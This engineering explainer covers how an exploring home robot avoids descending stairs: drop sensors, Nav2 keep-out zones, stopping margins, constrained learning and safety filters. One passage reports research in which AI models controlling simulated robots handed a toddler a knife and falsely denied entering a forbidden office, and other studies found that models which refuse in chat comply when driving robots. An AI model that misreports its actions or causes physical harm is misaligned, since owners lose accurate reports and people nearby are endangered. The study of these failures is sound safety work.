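Aiming a sensor further ahead lets a robot travel faster, but the sensor measures depth less well. Favey and colleagues built a small sensor for electric wheelchairs, which weigh about 150 kg and may carry someone who can't see a kerb. It shines three laser beams on the ground about 1 m ahead, and a camera 15 mm from the laser records where each spot appears. The spot shifts across the image as the ground gets nearer or further away, which gives the distance to within about 1.5 cm.

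They chose 1 m after measuring the chair's braking distance with a 70 kg user on flat ground:

| Speed | Braking distance |
|---|---|
| 2.1 km/h | 34 cm |
| 3.0 km/h | 66.5 cm |
| 6.4 km/h | 122.2 cm |
| 8.8 km/h | 184.3 cm |
| 10.5 km/h | 217.2 cm |

A warning at 1 m is enough at speeds up to about 5 km/h, and the team limited the chair to 3 km/h for safety. To go faster, they would have to aim the beams further ahead, at a shallower angle. A shallower beam can hit the far side of a hollow before it reaches the bottom. Their arrangement can measure a hollow 20 cm wide to a depth of 14 cm, the deepest drop they expect at a kerb, because the beam falls 0.7 m for every metre it travels forward. From the same height, a beam aimed 2 m ahead would fall half as steeply and measure only 7 cm of the same hollow, so a dangerous hole could look like a harmless dip.

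The software receives 30 distance readings a second and compares the average of the latest three with the average of the three before them. A large jump means a drop, while a gentle ramp produces only a slow rise. The chair can react in 100 ms, the time needed for three new readings. The first version gave a false alarm when the beam passed over a cardboard box and fell back to the floor behind it, because the reading jumped as if the floor had dropped away. The revised version records the distance to flat ground at start-up and ignores any jump that does not go below ground level, so the chair must always start on flat ground.

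Over a deep stairwell, no light comes back and the readings become random. The same thing happens when the chair is almost touching a wall. To tell the two cases apart, the software checks the horizontal infrared and ultrasonic sensors. The chair may creep forward if they detect something close, but if they detect nothing, the software treats the random readings as a drop and blocks that direction.

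Favey and colleagues demonstrated the sensor at stairs and kerbs, including in full sun, and tried the complete system with six disabled users, but they give no detection rate. One user, who already drove well in familiar places, found the 3 km/h limit too frustrating and preferred to do without the system.

Baum, Chobot and colleagues (2018), in *Negative obstacle detection using LiDAr sensors for a robotic wheelchair*, also looked for sharp increases in distance, using a lidar that scans a single line. They report that a wheelchair detected drops of 7.5 cm or more with 90% accuracy, and a test robot detected drops of 6 cm or more with 88% accuracy. Full-size stairs may be easier to detect than these small drops. A wheelchair user who can see the stairs might tolerate one miss in ten, but a robot that explores alone approaches drops too often to depend on such a sensor by itself.

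### Treating missing measurements as evidence

A robot can detect a possible drop without seeing the steps, by finding a gap in its measurements where a flat floor would have produced some. Morton and Olson, in *Positive and Negative Obstacle Detection using the HLD Classifier*, used this idea on small wheeled robots. Their software finds the nearest visible ground on either side of a gap and calculates the height difference and distance between the two points. It also records how densely the measurements cover the area, and assigns lower confidence where they are sparse.

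A simpler rule, tested for comparison, allowed for slopes of up to 20°. It did not detect a 12 cm kerb until the robot was 18 cm away, because across a 20 cm gap the kerb was indistinguishable from a permitted slope plus a small bump. The robot travelled 0.5 m during each sweep of its lidar, so detection at 18 cm was much too late.

Their results also show that a method can have a high overall detection rate and still fail on drops, because walls and other upright objects are easy to detect. On 30 hand-labelled maps, the new classifier correctly marked 87% of obstacle points and wrongly marked 3% of drivable ground as obstacles. A crude method that examined each map square separately marked 91% of the obstacle points, but in their tests it did not detect a single drop at a safe distance.

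#### Virtual surfaces

In *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation*, Hines, Stepanas and colleagues (2020) used the gap to estimate slope. They developed the method for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for robots that explore tunnels, caves and underground buildings.

The robot divides the space around it into 10 cm cubes and labels each one occupied, free or unobserved. A laser beam that passes over an edge shows that the cubes along its path are free, but gives no information about the cubes below. The software places a virtual surface wherever a free cube sits directly above an unobserved one. The real ground cannot be higher than this surface, so it must slope down at least as steeply as the surface does. As the robot approaches the edge, its view gets steeper and so does the virtual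 surface. Either the real ground comes into view, or the virtual surface becomes too steep to drive on.

On the example landing, the gentlest possible slope beyond the top step is 14° when the camera is 2 m away and 27° when it is 1 m away. A robot that can manage ramps of up to 15° can therefore tell from about 1.9 m that the slope is too steep, well before the first tread becomes visible at 0.78 m. This requires measurements of something beyond the edge, such as the far wall of the stairwell.

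Hines and colleagues compared three rules in simulation, with ten runs for each combination:

| Rule for unseen ground | Avoided falling into a trench | Reached a goal down a hidden ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Use the virtual surface's slope | 100% | 100% |
| Always treat it as impassable | 100% | 0% |
| Always treat it as passable | 0% | 100% |

The field evidence consists of three runs in which a real robot approached a drop or slope. At a rock cliff in a cave, the robot first planned a path straight over the edge. As it got closer, the virtual surface steepened, and the robot backed up and chose another way. It did the same at the edge of a platform. In the remaining run, it correctly labelled a slope it could drive down as passable.

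The method has serious weaknesses near an edge. The map took seconds to update after the robot was close enough to judge a drop, and the researchers warn that the robot could drive off the edge in the meantime. With a delay of 2 s, the example robot could go no faster than about 0.25 m/s if it relied on seeing the first tread. On slopes that steepened gradually, the robot often slid towards the drop while still examining it. The software also marked the ends of narrow trenches as impassable when the robot could easily have crossed them.

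Virtual surfaces give an optimistic estimate of unseen ground because a rescue robot has to find ramps. A home robot on a landing doesn't need to drive up to an edge to inspect it, so treating all unseen ground as impassable suits it better. The drawback is that furniture also hides the floor, so the robot couldn't go behind the sofa until it had seen the floor there.

#### The coverage check

Gaps in the lidar data also appear where there is no drop, because the lidar has not yet scanned the floor. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, saw this when a robot turned out of a narrow passage into a new room. The robot briefly had few measurements of the room, and its software reported drops that did not exist. The team, from Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, added a coverage check.

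For each square of the map, the software counts how often the robot has had a clear view of it and keeps a running average of the robot's positions at those times. It accepts a gap as a drop only when the robot is more than a set distance from that average position. A gap that still appears from a different viewpoint is less likely to result from a chance arrangement of laser beams.

The check reduces false alarms but delays real ones. When a robot drives straight towards the stairs at a steady speed, the average viewpoint trails behind it by half the distance it has covered. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the robot would have to drive 1 m before it accepted the drop. If it started in the middle of the example landing, it would then be 1 m from the edge, with time to stop, but if it started 1.2 m from the edge, it would have only 0.2 m left. The robot should therefore stay out of any gap it has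 not yet confirmed. STEP can do something close to this because its more cautious settings assign a high risk to poorly observed ground.

Dixit and colleagues used the system in the 2021 final of the DARPA challenge, held in a cavern in Louisville. One part of the course had stairs in a narrow corridor, which made the drop harder to detect. They report that their robots planned safe paths there and in the other difficult areas they describe, but they don't say how many drops the software found or missed, or how many false alarms remained after the check.

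#### Filling the gaps in advance

A robot can also look for gaps after a drive, when there is no hurry. In *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024), Mozzarelli, Specchia and colleagues had a person steer a two-wheeled delivery robot round the area while it recorded lidar data. Their software then filled each blank square in the map with the lowest height among its neighbours, and repeated this until no blanks were left. The filled area meets the upper pavement in a sudden step, which the software can detect in the same way as a wall.

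Filling the blanks also created false steps wherever the data had a small hole. The software discarded any step that did not touch ground it had separately classed as too rough to cross. In a test on a city square with a pavement edge, the team planned 1,000 random trips on both the automatic map and a hand-drawn one. The automatic map wrongly allowed 8 of the 780 trips that the hand-drawn map ruled out. This approach suits an exploration boundary because a person is in control during the mapping and the robot starts to learn only afterwards.

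### How often robots detect stairs going down

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to report a separate detection rate for descending stairs. Most stair detectors look for ascending stairs, whose edges form a regular pattern visible from across a room.

*TRISTAR* (2026), a system for small search-and-rescue drones, is a typical stair detector. It combines three signals: regular horizontal edges, consistent lines across the image, and distance that increases steadily from the bottom of the image to the top. Its response drops sharply on a flat surface. A robot looking across a landing at a staircase going down sees a flat surface and no steps, so the first two signals would have little to detect.

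The robot in *Stairway to Success* (2025) recognizes ascending stairs directly in its camera image. For descending stairs, it looks for points below floor level and sudden jumps in distance, then tilts its camera 30° downwards and moves closer to confirm. This procedure is reasonable for a robot that is meant to use the stairs, but one that has to avoid them should stop at the first sign of a drop.

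The most thorough recent measurements are of how accurately a robot locates a staircase it has already detected. Sriganesh, Shirose and Travers (2025), in *A Bayesian Modeling Framework for Estimation and Ground Segmentation of Cluttered Staircases*, tested their method on 17 real staircases and 6 simulated ones. On the real ones, the estimated position of the steps was off by an average of 3.6 cm horizontally and 2.3 cm vertically. These averages combine stairs going up with stairs going down, and a person steered the robot around each staircase so that its sensors captured all of it. The figures are useful for deciding how far from a known staircase to draw a boundary, but they don't measure how often a robot would fail to detect one.

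Caroleo and colleagues come closer to a cheap solution for homes by fitting a four-legged robot with eight time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance from the travel time of light. Each sensor costs about $10, compared with about $400 for a depth camera, and works from 2 cm to 4 m. With an operator driving it, the robot went up and down an irregular three-step staircase successfully in all ten trials. When the team removed three of the eight sensors in simulation, the success rate on the hardest obstacle course fell from 100% to 67.5%. Neither experiment tested whether the sensors would warn a robot about an unexpected staircase.

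Until such figures exist, a designer has to measure the detection rate on the robot itself, at real descending stairs, while someone holds the robot by a tether.

### Choosing sensors that cover each other's gaps

The ranges and failures below come mainly from Favey et al., Hines et al. and Caroleo et al., and from the calculations for the example robot. The last column is a judgement about which other sensor is least likely to fail in the same conditions.

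| Sensor | Range for drops | When it fails | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared cliff sensor | Directly below it | False alarms on black floors; misses when dirty, in strong sunlight or at high speed | Depth camera or time-of-flight sensor aimed ahead |
| Angled laser beams | About 1 m ahead | Holes between the beams; same lost signal at a wall and a deep drop | Horizontal infrared or ultrasonic sensor |
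| Infrared depth camera | 0.78 m for the first tread, from a height of 0.5 m | Direct sunlight; aimed too high | Angled laser beams |
| Small time-of-flight sensors | Up to 4 m, less where the floor hides the drop | Noisy, coarse measurements; small or thin objects | Cliff sensor |
| Lidar | Long for walls, short for drops | No signal from water or black surfaces; the robot's body blocks nearby floor | Cliff sensor |
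| Ultrasonic sensor | Up to about 2 m | No echo from smooth surfaces at a slant; false echoes | Angled laser beams |
| Ordinary camera | Depends on the software | Dim light; no direct measure of distance | Time-of-flight sensors |

The example robot could sensibly combine a depth camera, mounted at 0.5 m and tilted downwards, with cliff sensors around its rim. The camera detects drops early enough for the robot to stop from top speed, and the cliff sensors protect it at lower speeds if the camera misses an edge. Whenever the camera's view of the floor ahead is incomplete, the robot should slow down enough to stop using the cliff sensors alone.

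If the camera missed one approach in 100 and the cliff sensors missed one in 1,000, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same approach once in 100,000. But the failures may be related, since sunlight at the top of the stairs could blind both.

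## Drawing the boundary and choosing the margin

A boundary set in advance still works when the robot's drop sensors fail, because someone has already worked out where the stairs are. But it depends on things that can also fail, such as a closed gate or an accurate map.

### Five kinds of boundary

| Boundary | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gate or closed door | Someone to fit it and keep it shut | Someone leaves it open |
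| Magnetic strip or beacon | A matching sensor on the robot, and a strip that stays put or a beacon with power | The strip moves, or the battery runs out |
| Keep-out zone on a map | A map and a good estimate of the robot's position | The robot is wrong about where it is |
| Surveyed floor only | A survey of all the floor the robot may use | The survey approves dangerous floor, or a hazard appears later |
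| Rule stated in words | Software that can find the things the words refer to | The software misreads the scene or misplaces the boundary |

A gate is the only one of these that still works when the robot's software has crashed. Roborock, which makes robot vacuums, tells owners of its Saros 10R to "always use a physical security barrier" on a raised floor, such as the upper level of a duplex. The vacuum has cliff sensors, but Roborock warns that shoes, mats and other low objects near the stairs can make the sensors malfunction. A gate doesn't protect the robot if someone leaves it open. A family that uses the gate 20 times a day and forgets to shut it once in 200 times will leave it open about once every ten days.

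Sensors in the robot can detect a magnetic strip laid on the floor. Samsung's *How to set up boundaries, no go zones and spot clean* recommends a strip for edges with a drop of less than 5 cm, which the company's Jet Bot vacuum cannot detect. According to Vorwerk's *Why does my robot vacuum cleaner cross over the magnetic strip*, the robot's brush can push a short strip aside, especially on a hard floor, and a deep carpet on top of the strip can put it out of the sensors' range. The risk of tripping is also a serious drawback at the top of a staircase. Digital Trends' *How to set up boundaries and virtual barriers for robot vacuums* warns that the strip is rather thick and can trip people if they don't stick it down properly.

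A beacon is a small device that marks an invisible line across the floor. ManualsLib's *Using the virtual wall* describes one with a range of 4 m, enough to cover the 3 m top step of the example landing. It has to stand more than 3 m from the charging base to avoid interference, so the charger would have to go near the far wall. Someone also has to switch the beacon on.

Manufacturers disagree about whether a zone drawn on a map is enough to keep a robot away from stairs and similar hazards. Tapo's *How to set blocked areas using No-Go Zones and Virtual Wall* suggests drawing a line in a phone app to keep a vacuum away from stairs. MOVA's *In Which Areas Should I Set Up Virtual No Go Zones* recommends zones for keeping robot mowers out of swimming pools and away from cliffs. But ManualsLib's *Instructions for use*, from the manual of a robot vacuum, limits zones to customizing the cleaning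 area and warns that they "should not be used to isolate hazards". The manufacturer may partly be protecting itself from liability, but the manual also gives a technical reason: the robot may lose its zones if someone moves it by hand or makes significant changes to the home. The stricter advice makes more sense for a 20 kg robot above a staircase.

### How a map-based zone works

Nav2 is a widely used open-source navigation system for robots. It divides the floor into a grid of square cells, called a costmap, and gives each cell a number that represents how undesirable it is for the robot to be there. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains how to add a keep-out zone:

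1. The designer copies the robot's floor map, which is an ordinary image file, and paints the zone black in an image editor.
2. Nav2 converts the darkness of each pixel into a value for the matching cell. A value of 0 means free and 100 means forbidden. The robot may enter cells with values from 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the harder the planner tries to get it out again. A value of −1 means unknown.
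3. A component called the keep-out filter adds these values to the costmap.
4. The planner looks for a cheap route that avoids the forbidden cells.

The default conversion in step 2 produces only free, forbidden and unknown cells. If the designer paints the top of the stairs mid-grey instead of black, those cells become unknown, not forbidden.

Nav2 keeps two costmaps, a global one for planning routes and a local one for steering. If the filter is applied only to the global costmap, the planned route avoids the zone, but the robot could still stray into it. Applying it only to the local costmap keeps the robot out, but the planned route may still cross the zone. Nav2 generally recommends applying the filter to both. But a learner that sends commands directly to the wheels bypasses the planner, so a safety filter (covered in the next section) has to check those commands against the same map.

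Nav2 also raises the cost of cells near obstacles, which it calls inflation. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, cells within the robot's radius of an obstacle become forbidden to its centre. Beyond that, the cost falls exponentially, and by default it stops 0.55 m from the obstacle. In Nav2's source code, the cost at distance d from an obstacle, for a robot of radius r and with the default settings, is

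cost = 252 × e^(−10(d − r)).

For the example robot, the cost is about 153 at 0.30 m and 34 at 0.45 m. The planner will still route the robot through these cells if every other path costs more, so the margin beside a staircase has to consist of forbidden cells.

Inflation does not apply to keep-out zones unless the designer adds a second inflation layer. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that without this layer, some planners keep only the robot's centre out of the zone, so its edge can extend into it. *Costmap filters*, from the robot manufacturer PAL Robotics, gives an example configuration that includes the extra layer.

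### Calculating the margin

The margin is the distance between the top step and the nearest point to which the learner may drive the robot's centre. It has to cover the worst case, in which the robot reaches the boundary at full speed, heading straight for the stairs, and is closer to them than it calculates. For a robot moving at speed v, with delay τ, braking a and radius r,

margin = vτ + v²/(2a) + position error + map error + r.

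| Part of the margin | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance | 0.5 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | (0.5 m/s)² / (2 × 1 m/s²) | 0.125 m |
| Position error | Assumed | 0.15 m |
| Map error | Assumed | 0.05 m |
| Body radius | From the robot's dimensions | 0.25 m |
| **Total** | | **0.675 m** |

If both errors are as large as the margin allows, the robot stops with its rim exactly at the edge. The designer should replace the two assumed values with the largest errors measured on the real robot. The 0.05 m allowed for map error is only a little more than the 3.6 cm average that Sriganesh and colleagues found when locating real steps, so some errors would probably exceed it. For a hazard as serious as a staircase, it is safer to add the two errors in full. Engineers often combine unrelated errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but that would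 make the margin here about 4 cm narrower.

The margin is a strip 0.675 m deep and 3 m wide, which covers about 2 m², or roughly a sixth of the 12 m² landing. At half the speed, 0.25 m/s, the reaction distance falls to 0.05 m and the braking distance to 0.03 m, so the margin is 0.53 m. However slowly the robot moves, the margin cannot fall below 0.45 m, because the errors and the radius do not depend on speed. A slippery floor increases the margin. If a loose rug halved the robot's deceleration, the margin at top speed would grow to 0.80 m.

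On a Nav2 map with 5 cm cells, the designer would round 0.675 m up to 14 cells, or 0.70 m. That depth is right if the zone applies only to the robot's centre. If the extra inflation layer adds the 0.25 m radius, a painted strip of 0.45 m is enough. With the narrower strip but no inflation layer, the robot could come 0.25 m too close.

### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A fixed line excludes floor that the robot could use safely if it moved slowly. The alternative is to let it approach the stairs at any speed from which it can still stop. If d is the measured distance from the robot's centre to the top step, and 0.45 m covers the errors and the radius, the remaining distance has to be enough for reacting and braking:

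vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d − 0.45 m.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²τ² + 2a(d − 0.45)) − aτ.

| Distance from centre to top step | Speed limit for the example robot |
|---|---|
| 0.675 m or more | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.53 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0 |

This reduces the excluded strip from a sixth of the landing to about a ninth, but the robot has to track its distance from the stairs continuously and obey a speed limit that keeps changing. The changing limit can also interfere with learning, because the same command moves the robot less far near the stairs than elsewhere. For the robot to learn correctly, its state has to include the current speed limit.

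*Speed Restriction Support Now Available*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, announced a simpler tool in Nav2, a filter that lowers the robot's maximum speed in areas marked on the map. A designer could forbid all floor within 0.53 m of the top step and set a limit of 0.25 m/s in a band outside it. The band would have to extend out to about 0.73 m from the step, because the robot needs almost 0.2 m to react and slow down from its top speed.

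### Listing permitted floor or forbidden floor

A designer can mark the dangerous floor and let the robot explore everywhere else, or mark the safe floor and keep the robot within it. Both methods can produce the same map if someone has examined every part of the house. If nobody has classified part of the floor, the robot may explore it under the first method but not the second.

This matters especially for a curious robot, because floor that nobody has surveyed is often also new to the robot and earns a high novelty reward. Suppose a house has 20 places that ought to be excluded, and the person listing them has an independent 5% chance of overlooking each one. A forbidden list then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of missing at least one. A permitted list is safer in an unsurveyed home, because forgetting a room only keeps the robot out of it until someone notices. A mistake is dangerous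 only if the person approves floor that contains a hazard.

Nav2 supports both methods. In a warehouse, a designer can mark lanes and permitted areas as free and everything else as forbidden. However, one of Nav2's standard planners allows routes through unknown space by default. This suits a delivery robot that has to find a way through, but the designer of an exploring robot should switch it off.

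The survey software that Mozzarelli and colleagues built for a delivery robot produces a list of permitted map cells. The software permits a cell only if it has no raised obstacle or drop, is smooth enough and belongs to floor that the survey has covered. Floor counts as covered only if the lidar detected the ground there and that ground connects to ground the robot drove over. The drawback of this caution is that the automatic map blocked 17 of the 220 test trips that were possible on the hand-drawn map, nearly always because the software had misclassified the destination.

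The 8 impossible trips that it wrongly allowed also had misclassified destinations, and none came from a false route through an obstacle. That is reassuring for a delivery robot, whose operator chooses sensible destinations, but a curious robot may eventually choose any open cell, including a misclassified one.

A robot can also build a permitted list as it drives. Murarka and Kuipers, in *A Stereo Vision Based Mapping Algorithm for Detecting Inclines, Drop-offs, and Obstacles*, start with the floor under the robot, which they assume is safe. Their software adds a neighbouring surface only if its height differs from that of the safe surface by less than 5 cm in at least five cells along the join. The first tread of the example staircase, 0.18 m below the landing, would fail this test. The software labels surfaces it cannot reach this way as unsafe, and poorly observed ones as unknown. It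 also flags safe cells as possible drop-off edges if they lie beside unknown cells and close to lower ground. The robot should observe these cells again before going near them.

A robot with a permitted list still needs its drop sensors, because someone may open a hatch in approved floor. Combining the two lists also makes sense, by permitting only surveyed floor and then cutting out the stairs and their margin.

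### How a correct boundary goes wrong

#### Someone carries the robot to another floor

A map-based zone protects the robot only on the floor it was drawn for. Samsung's *Robot Vacuum Cleaners FAQs* describes a vacuum that picks the most suitable of its saved maps after someone moves it. But walls often line up from one storey to the next, so a robot using lidar could mistake the upstairs landing for the hall below. It would then load the hall's map, which lacks the keep-out zone for the descending stairs. After anyone lifts the robot, it should stay still until a person confirms which floor it is on.

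Someone may also put the robot down inside a keep-out zone. Nav2 has an optional setting that replaces the forbidden cost with a very high one so that the robot can drive out. Beside a staircase, leaving the setting off and having the robot call for help is safer, because the setting could also let the robot enter cells closer to the edge.

#### The position estimate drifts

A robot usually estimates its position from the turning of its wheels and corrects the estimate by recognizing its surroundings. If the wheel-based estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled and isn't corrected, the error uses up the 0.15 m in the margin after 7.5 m, or 15 seconds at top speed. If the robot is also wrong about its heading by 3°, it misplaces a zone 3 m away by about 0.16 m. According to its manufacturer, the K5 security robot that fell into a fountain had failed to detect that its wheels were slipping.

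Lidar News' *LiDAR Negative Obstacle Detection for Mobile Robots* (2016) makes the same point about hotel staircases, where a no-go area does nothing to stop a disoriented robot from falling. The article recommends a SICK laser scanner and lists a SICK employee as its contact, but its point about maps does not depend on that product. The robot should also track the uncertainty in its position and stop when that uncertainty exceeds the amount allowed in the margin.

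#### A door opens or a gate disappears

If a door was closed during the survey, the map shows it as part of the wall. When someone opens the door, the robot's sensors detect a gap with more floor behind it. A robot given a list of forbidden areas is allowed to go through, even if there is a cellar staircase on the other side. With a list of permitted areas instead, the floor behind the door stays off limits until someone surveys it.

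A gate causes a similar problem if the designer relies on it and leaves the stairs off the map. The designer should draw the keep-out zone as if the gate were not there. Tsai and colleagues argue that a restriction should stay active whenever the evidence for lifting it is missing or out of date. So if the designer allows a smaller margin while the gate is shut, the robot should use that margin only when it has just detected that the gate is closed.

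#### An arm reaches past the base

The margin formula treats the robot as a disc with a radius of 0.25 m, which is wrong if the robot has an arm. Such robots are already on sale. Consumer Reports' *We Tried It* describes the Roborock Saros Z70, a vacuum with an arm that can pick up items weighing up to 300 g. If the example robot's arm reached 0.4 m beyond its rim, the margin would grow to 1.075 m, more than a quarter of the landing. Keeping the arm folded near the stairs would leave more floor to explore.

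The arm could also drop something over the edge. A 300 g object falling the full 2.6 m lands with about 7.7 J, three times the energy of the robot hitting a wall at top speed. Folding the arm near the stairs reduces this danger too, as long as the robot first puts down whatever it is holding.

### Boundaries inferred from camera images and words

An owner may find it easier to tell the robot to stay away from the stairs than to draw a zone. The robot's software then has to find the stairs in its camera images and work out which floor the rule covers. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, go a step further. Their system, CORE, is the one whose trials Tsai and colleagues cite. It receives only a general instruction to behave safely and has to infer the specific rules itself. It works in four steps:

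1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, lists safe and unsafe regions. It describes each region as on a surface, near an object, around an object or between objects. For example, the area around a wet-floor sign is unsafe, and so are the gaps between traffic cones set out in a line.
2. A second model outlines these objects in the image. The software enlarges the outline for "around" and fills in the gap for "between".
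3. Depth measurements place the regions on a grid of 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the measurements in it are safe.
4. A controller limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. The limit, in metres per second, is a quarter of the distance in metres.

CORE lets the robot move on surfaces that the model labels as safe, except in regions it labels as unsafe. Its speed rule is much more cautious than the stopping-distance formula derived above. At 0.225 m from the line where the example robot must be stationary, the formula allows 0.5 m/s and CORE's rule allows about 0.06 m/s.

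Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They ran six tasks five times each. In three of the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller tried to take it somewhere it should not go. In the other three, the route was safe. CORE succeeded in 13 of the 15 unsafe trials and 13 of the 15 safe ones. An ordinary filter that only avoided physical obstacles completed all the safe trials but did not prevent the unsafe movement in any of the others.

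In one of CORE's four failures, the vision-language model misjudged the situation and set a rule so strict that it blocked a safe route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. None came from the controller that enforced the boundary, but its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because there were only 30 trials.

The team's simulations also show how much a rule in words depends on what its author knows about the building. The simulated robot faced 30 unsafe trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area:

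| Source of the rules | Unsafe trials handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Exact rules, given in advance by someone who knew the hazards | 29 of 30 |
| Rules that CORE inferred from camera images | 28 of 30 |
| General rules that a language model wrote without seeing the place | 5 of 30 |

"Stay away from the stairs" is a rule of the first kind, while "avoid hazards" is closer to the last.

CORE would have trouble with the example landing. None of its simulated tasks included a descending staircase, and apparently neither did its laboratory trials. The vision-language model took an average of 4.4 seconds to process an image, and placing the regions on the grid took another 0.75 seconds. In that time the example robot could travel almost 2.6 m at top speed, which is further than the top step is from the middle of the landing. CORE also discards depth measurements within 3 m of the robot, because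 nearby objects block the camera's view and make errors more likely. On a landing 4 m long, it could place the top step on its map only from the far end. The delay matters much less once the boundary is on the map, because the controller needs only about 0.04 seconds.

The model can also miss obvious hazards. In one of five simulated hospital runs, it listed a trash can and a table but not a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate a guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe if the model detects at least 75% of hazards in any surroundings, an assumption they acknowledge is not conservative. The calculation also assumes that the robot can process three images in 4 m of travel at 0.35 m/s, taking about 3 seconds for each. At the measured 4.4 seconds per image, it would have time for only two. Even if the guarantee held, one journey in ten could be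 unsafe, which is far too many near a staircase.

Inferred boundaries are therefore better suited to adding restrictions than to removing them. If the camera shows a wet floor, the robot can treat that part of the landing as closed for the day, but it should not open the floor beside the stairs just because a model classifies it as safe. Tsai and colleagues propose a similar rule for spoken requests. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the robot should stay out, because the guest has no authority to change the boundary.

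## Holding the learner inside the boundary

A boundary on a map stops a robot only if something connects it to the motors. A safety filter, which is separate from the learner, does this by checking every command before it reaches the motors. If it accounts for how quickly the robot can stop, the filter is more dependable than penalising the learner for crossing the boundary or telling it in words to stay back, neither of which is dependable enough at the top of a staircase.

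### Penalties and average limits

A penalty for falling can't prevent the first fall, and even after that, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the example robot earns a curiosity reward of 1 for each trip to the top step, and one trip in 1,000 ends in a fall with a penalty of 100. The penalty averages 0.1 per trip, so the robot still gains by going back.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives harm a limit of its own instead of mixing it into the reward. The usual form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost c as well as a reward r. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

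E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

while keeping

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over many runs, γ is the discount factor, and d is the budget, the highest average cost the designer will accept.

If a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, the average cost is the chance of a fall in each run. A budget of 0.01 then permits an average of ten falls in 1,000 runs. A budget of zero permits none in theory, but the robot has to estimate its average cost from experience, and it has no data on falls until it first falls. Many methods also adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the average cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. With any budget above zero, many runs in a row without a fall therefore make the penalty smaller.

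Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these methods guarantee safety only with some probability, and only once learning has converged. For safe exploration they set a stricter problem, in which the robot maximises the same reward subject to

kᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t and every constraint i.

Each kᵢ is a formula whose value becomes positive when the robot breaks a rule. On the example landing, it could be 0.675 m minus the distance from the robot's centre to the top step, which becomes positive when the robot enters the margin. A single violation breaks the constraint, however good the average is. To satisfy the constraint from its first action, the robot needs the formula in advance and a way to predict how each action will change its value.

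### Instructions in words

A language model has already learned from text that stairs are dangerous, but this knowledge may not carry over to action when the model controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested how well it carries over. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, which published it in December 2026. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot.

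The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they were much less safe and often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

The scenario closest to an exploration boundary involved a private office. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering the office although it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who relied on the robot's own account would think it had stayed out, but a separate component that logged the robot's position would show that it had gone in.

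Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't show how often a home robot would do the same. The models may also have treated the simulation as make-believe. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a simulated test of household hazards, agents often called the baby a doll and carried on unless their instructions stated that the scene was real.

Disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appears with real hardware. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared seven models in text and in simulation, and ran six of them on a physical two-armed robot. Models that refused requests in chat did not reliably refuse them when controlling the robot. *SayDo* (2026) tested six models on eleven simulated tasks with hazards such as fire near fabric, and also found failures that text-based tests miss. None of these studies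 involved learning by trial, which would add random and novelty-seeking actions to the same misunderstandings.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter does not depend on what the learner has understood. It handles every command in the same way:

1. The learner proposes an action, which may be random.
2. The filter reads the robot's estimated position and speed, and looks up the distance to the boundary on the map.
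3. It predicts the result of the action, using a model of how the robot moves.
4. If the result satisfies the safety rule, the filter sends the action to the motors unchanged.
5. If not, it sends the closest action that does satisfy the rule. If there is no such action, it uses the fallback action, such as braking.
6. It records both the proposed action and the one the robot carried out.

The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the filter's aim as changing the command as little as necessary, whatever controller produced it. Far from the boundary, the learner can therefore explore as if there were no filter.

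The filter can also cope with commands much worse than a learner's. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot received a constant command to accelerate forward at 2 m/s² down a hallway full of obstacles. The filter, which checked the command 20 times a second, steered the robot round the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a second test, a person tried to drive the robot into tree trunks in a forest, and the filter slowed it and turned it away. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a tree trunk is much easier to detect than a drop.

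### The simplest barrier rule

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive inside the safe area, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is a standard overview of the theory. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses.

In the simplest case, h is the remaining distance to the line where the robot must have stopped. For the example robot, this stop line is 0.45 m from the top step, which leaves room for the robot's radius and the errors in its position and map. The remaining distance shrinks at the speed v with which the robot approaches the line, so the rule becomes

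v ≤ αh.

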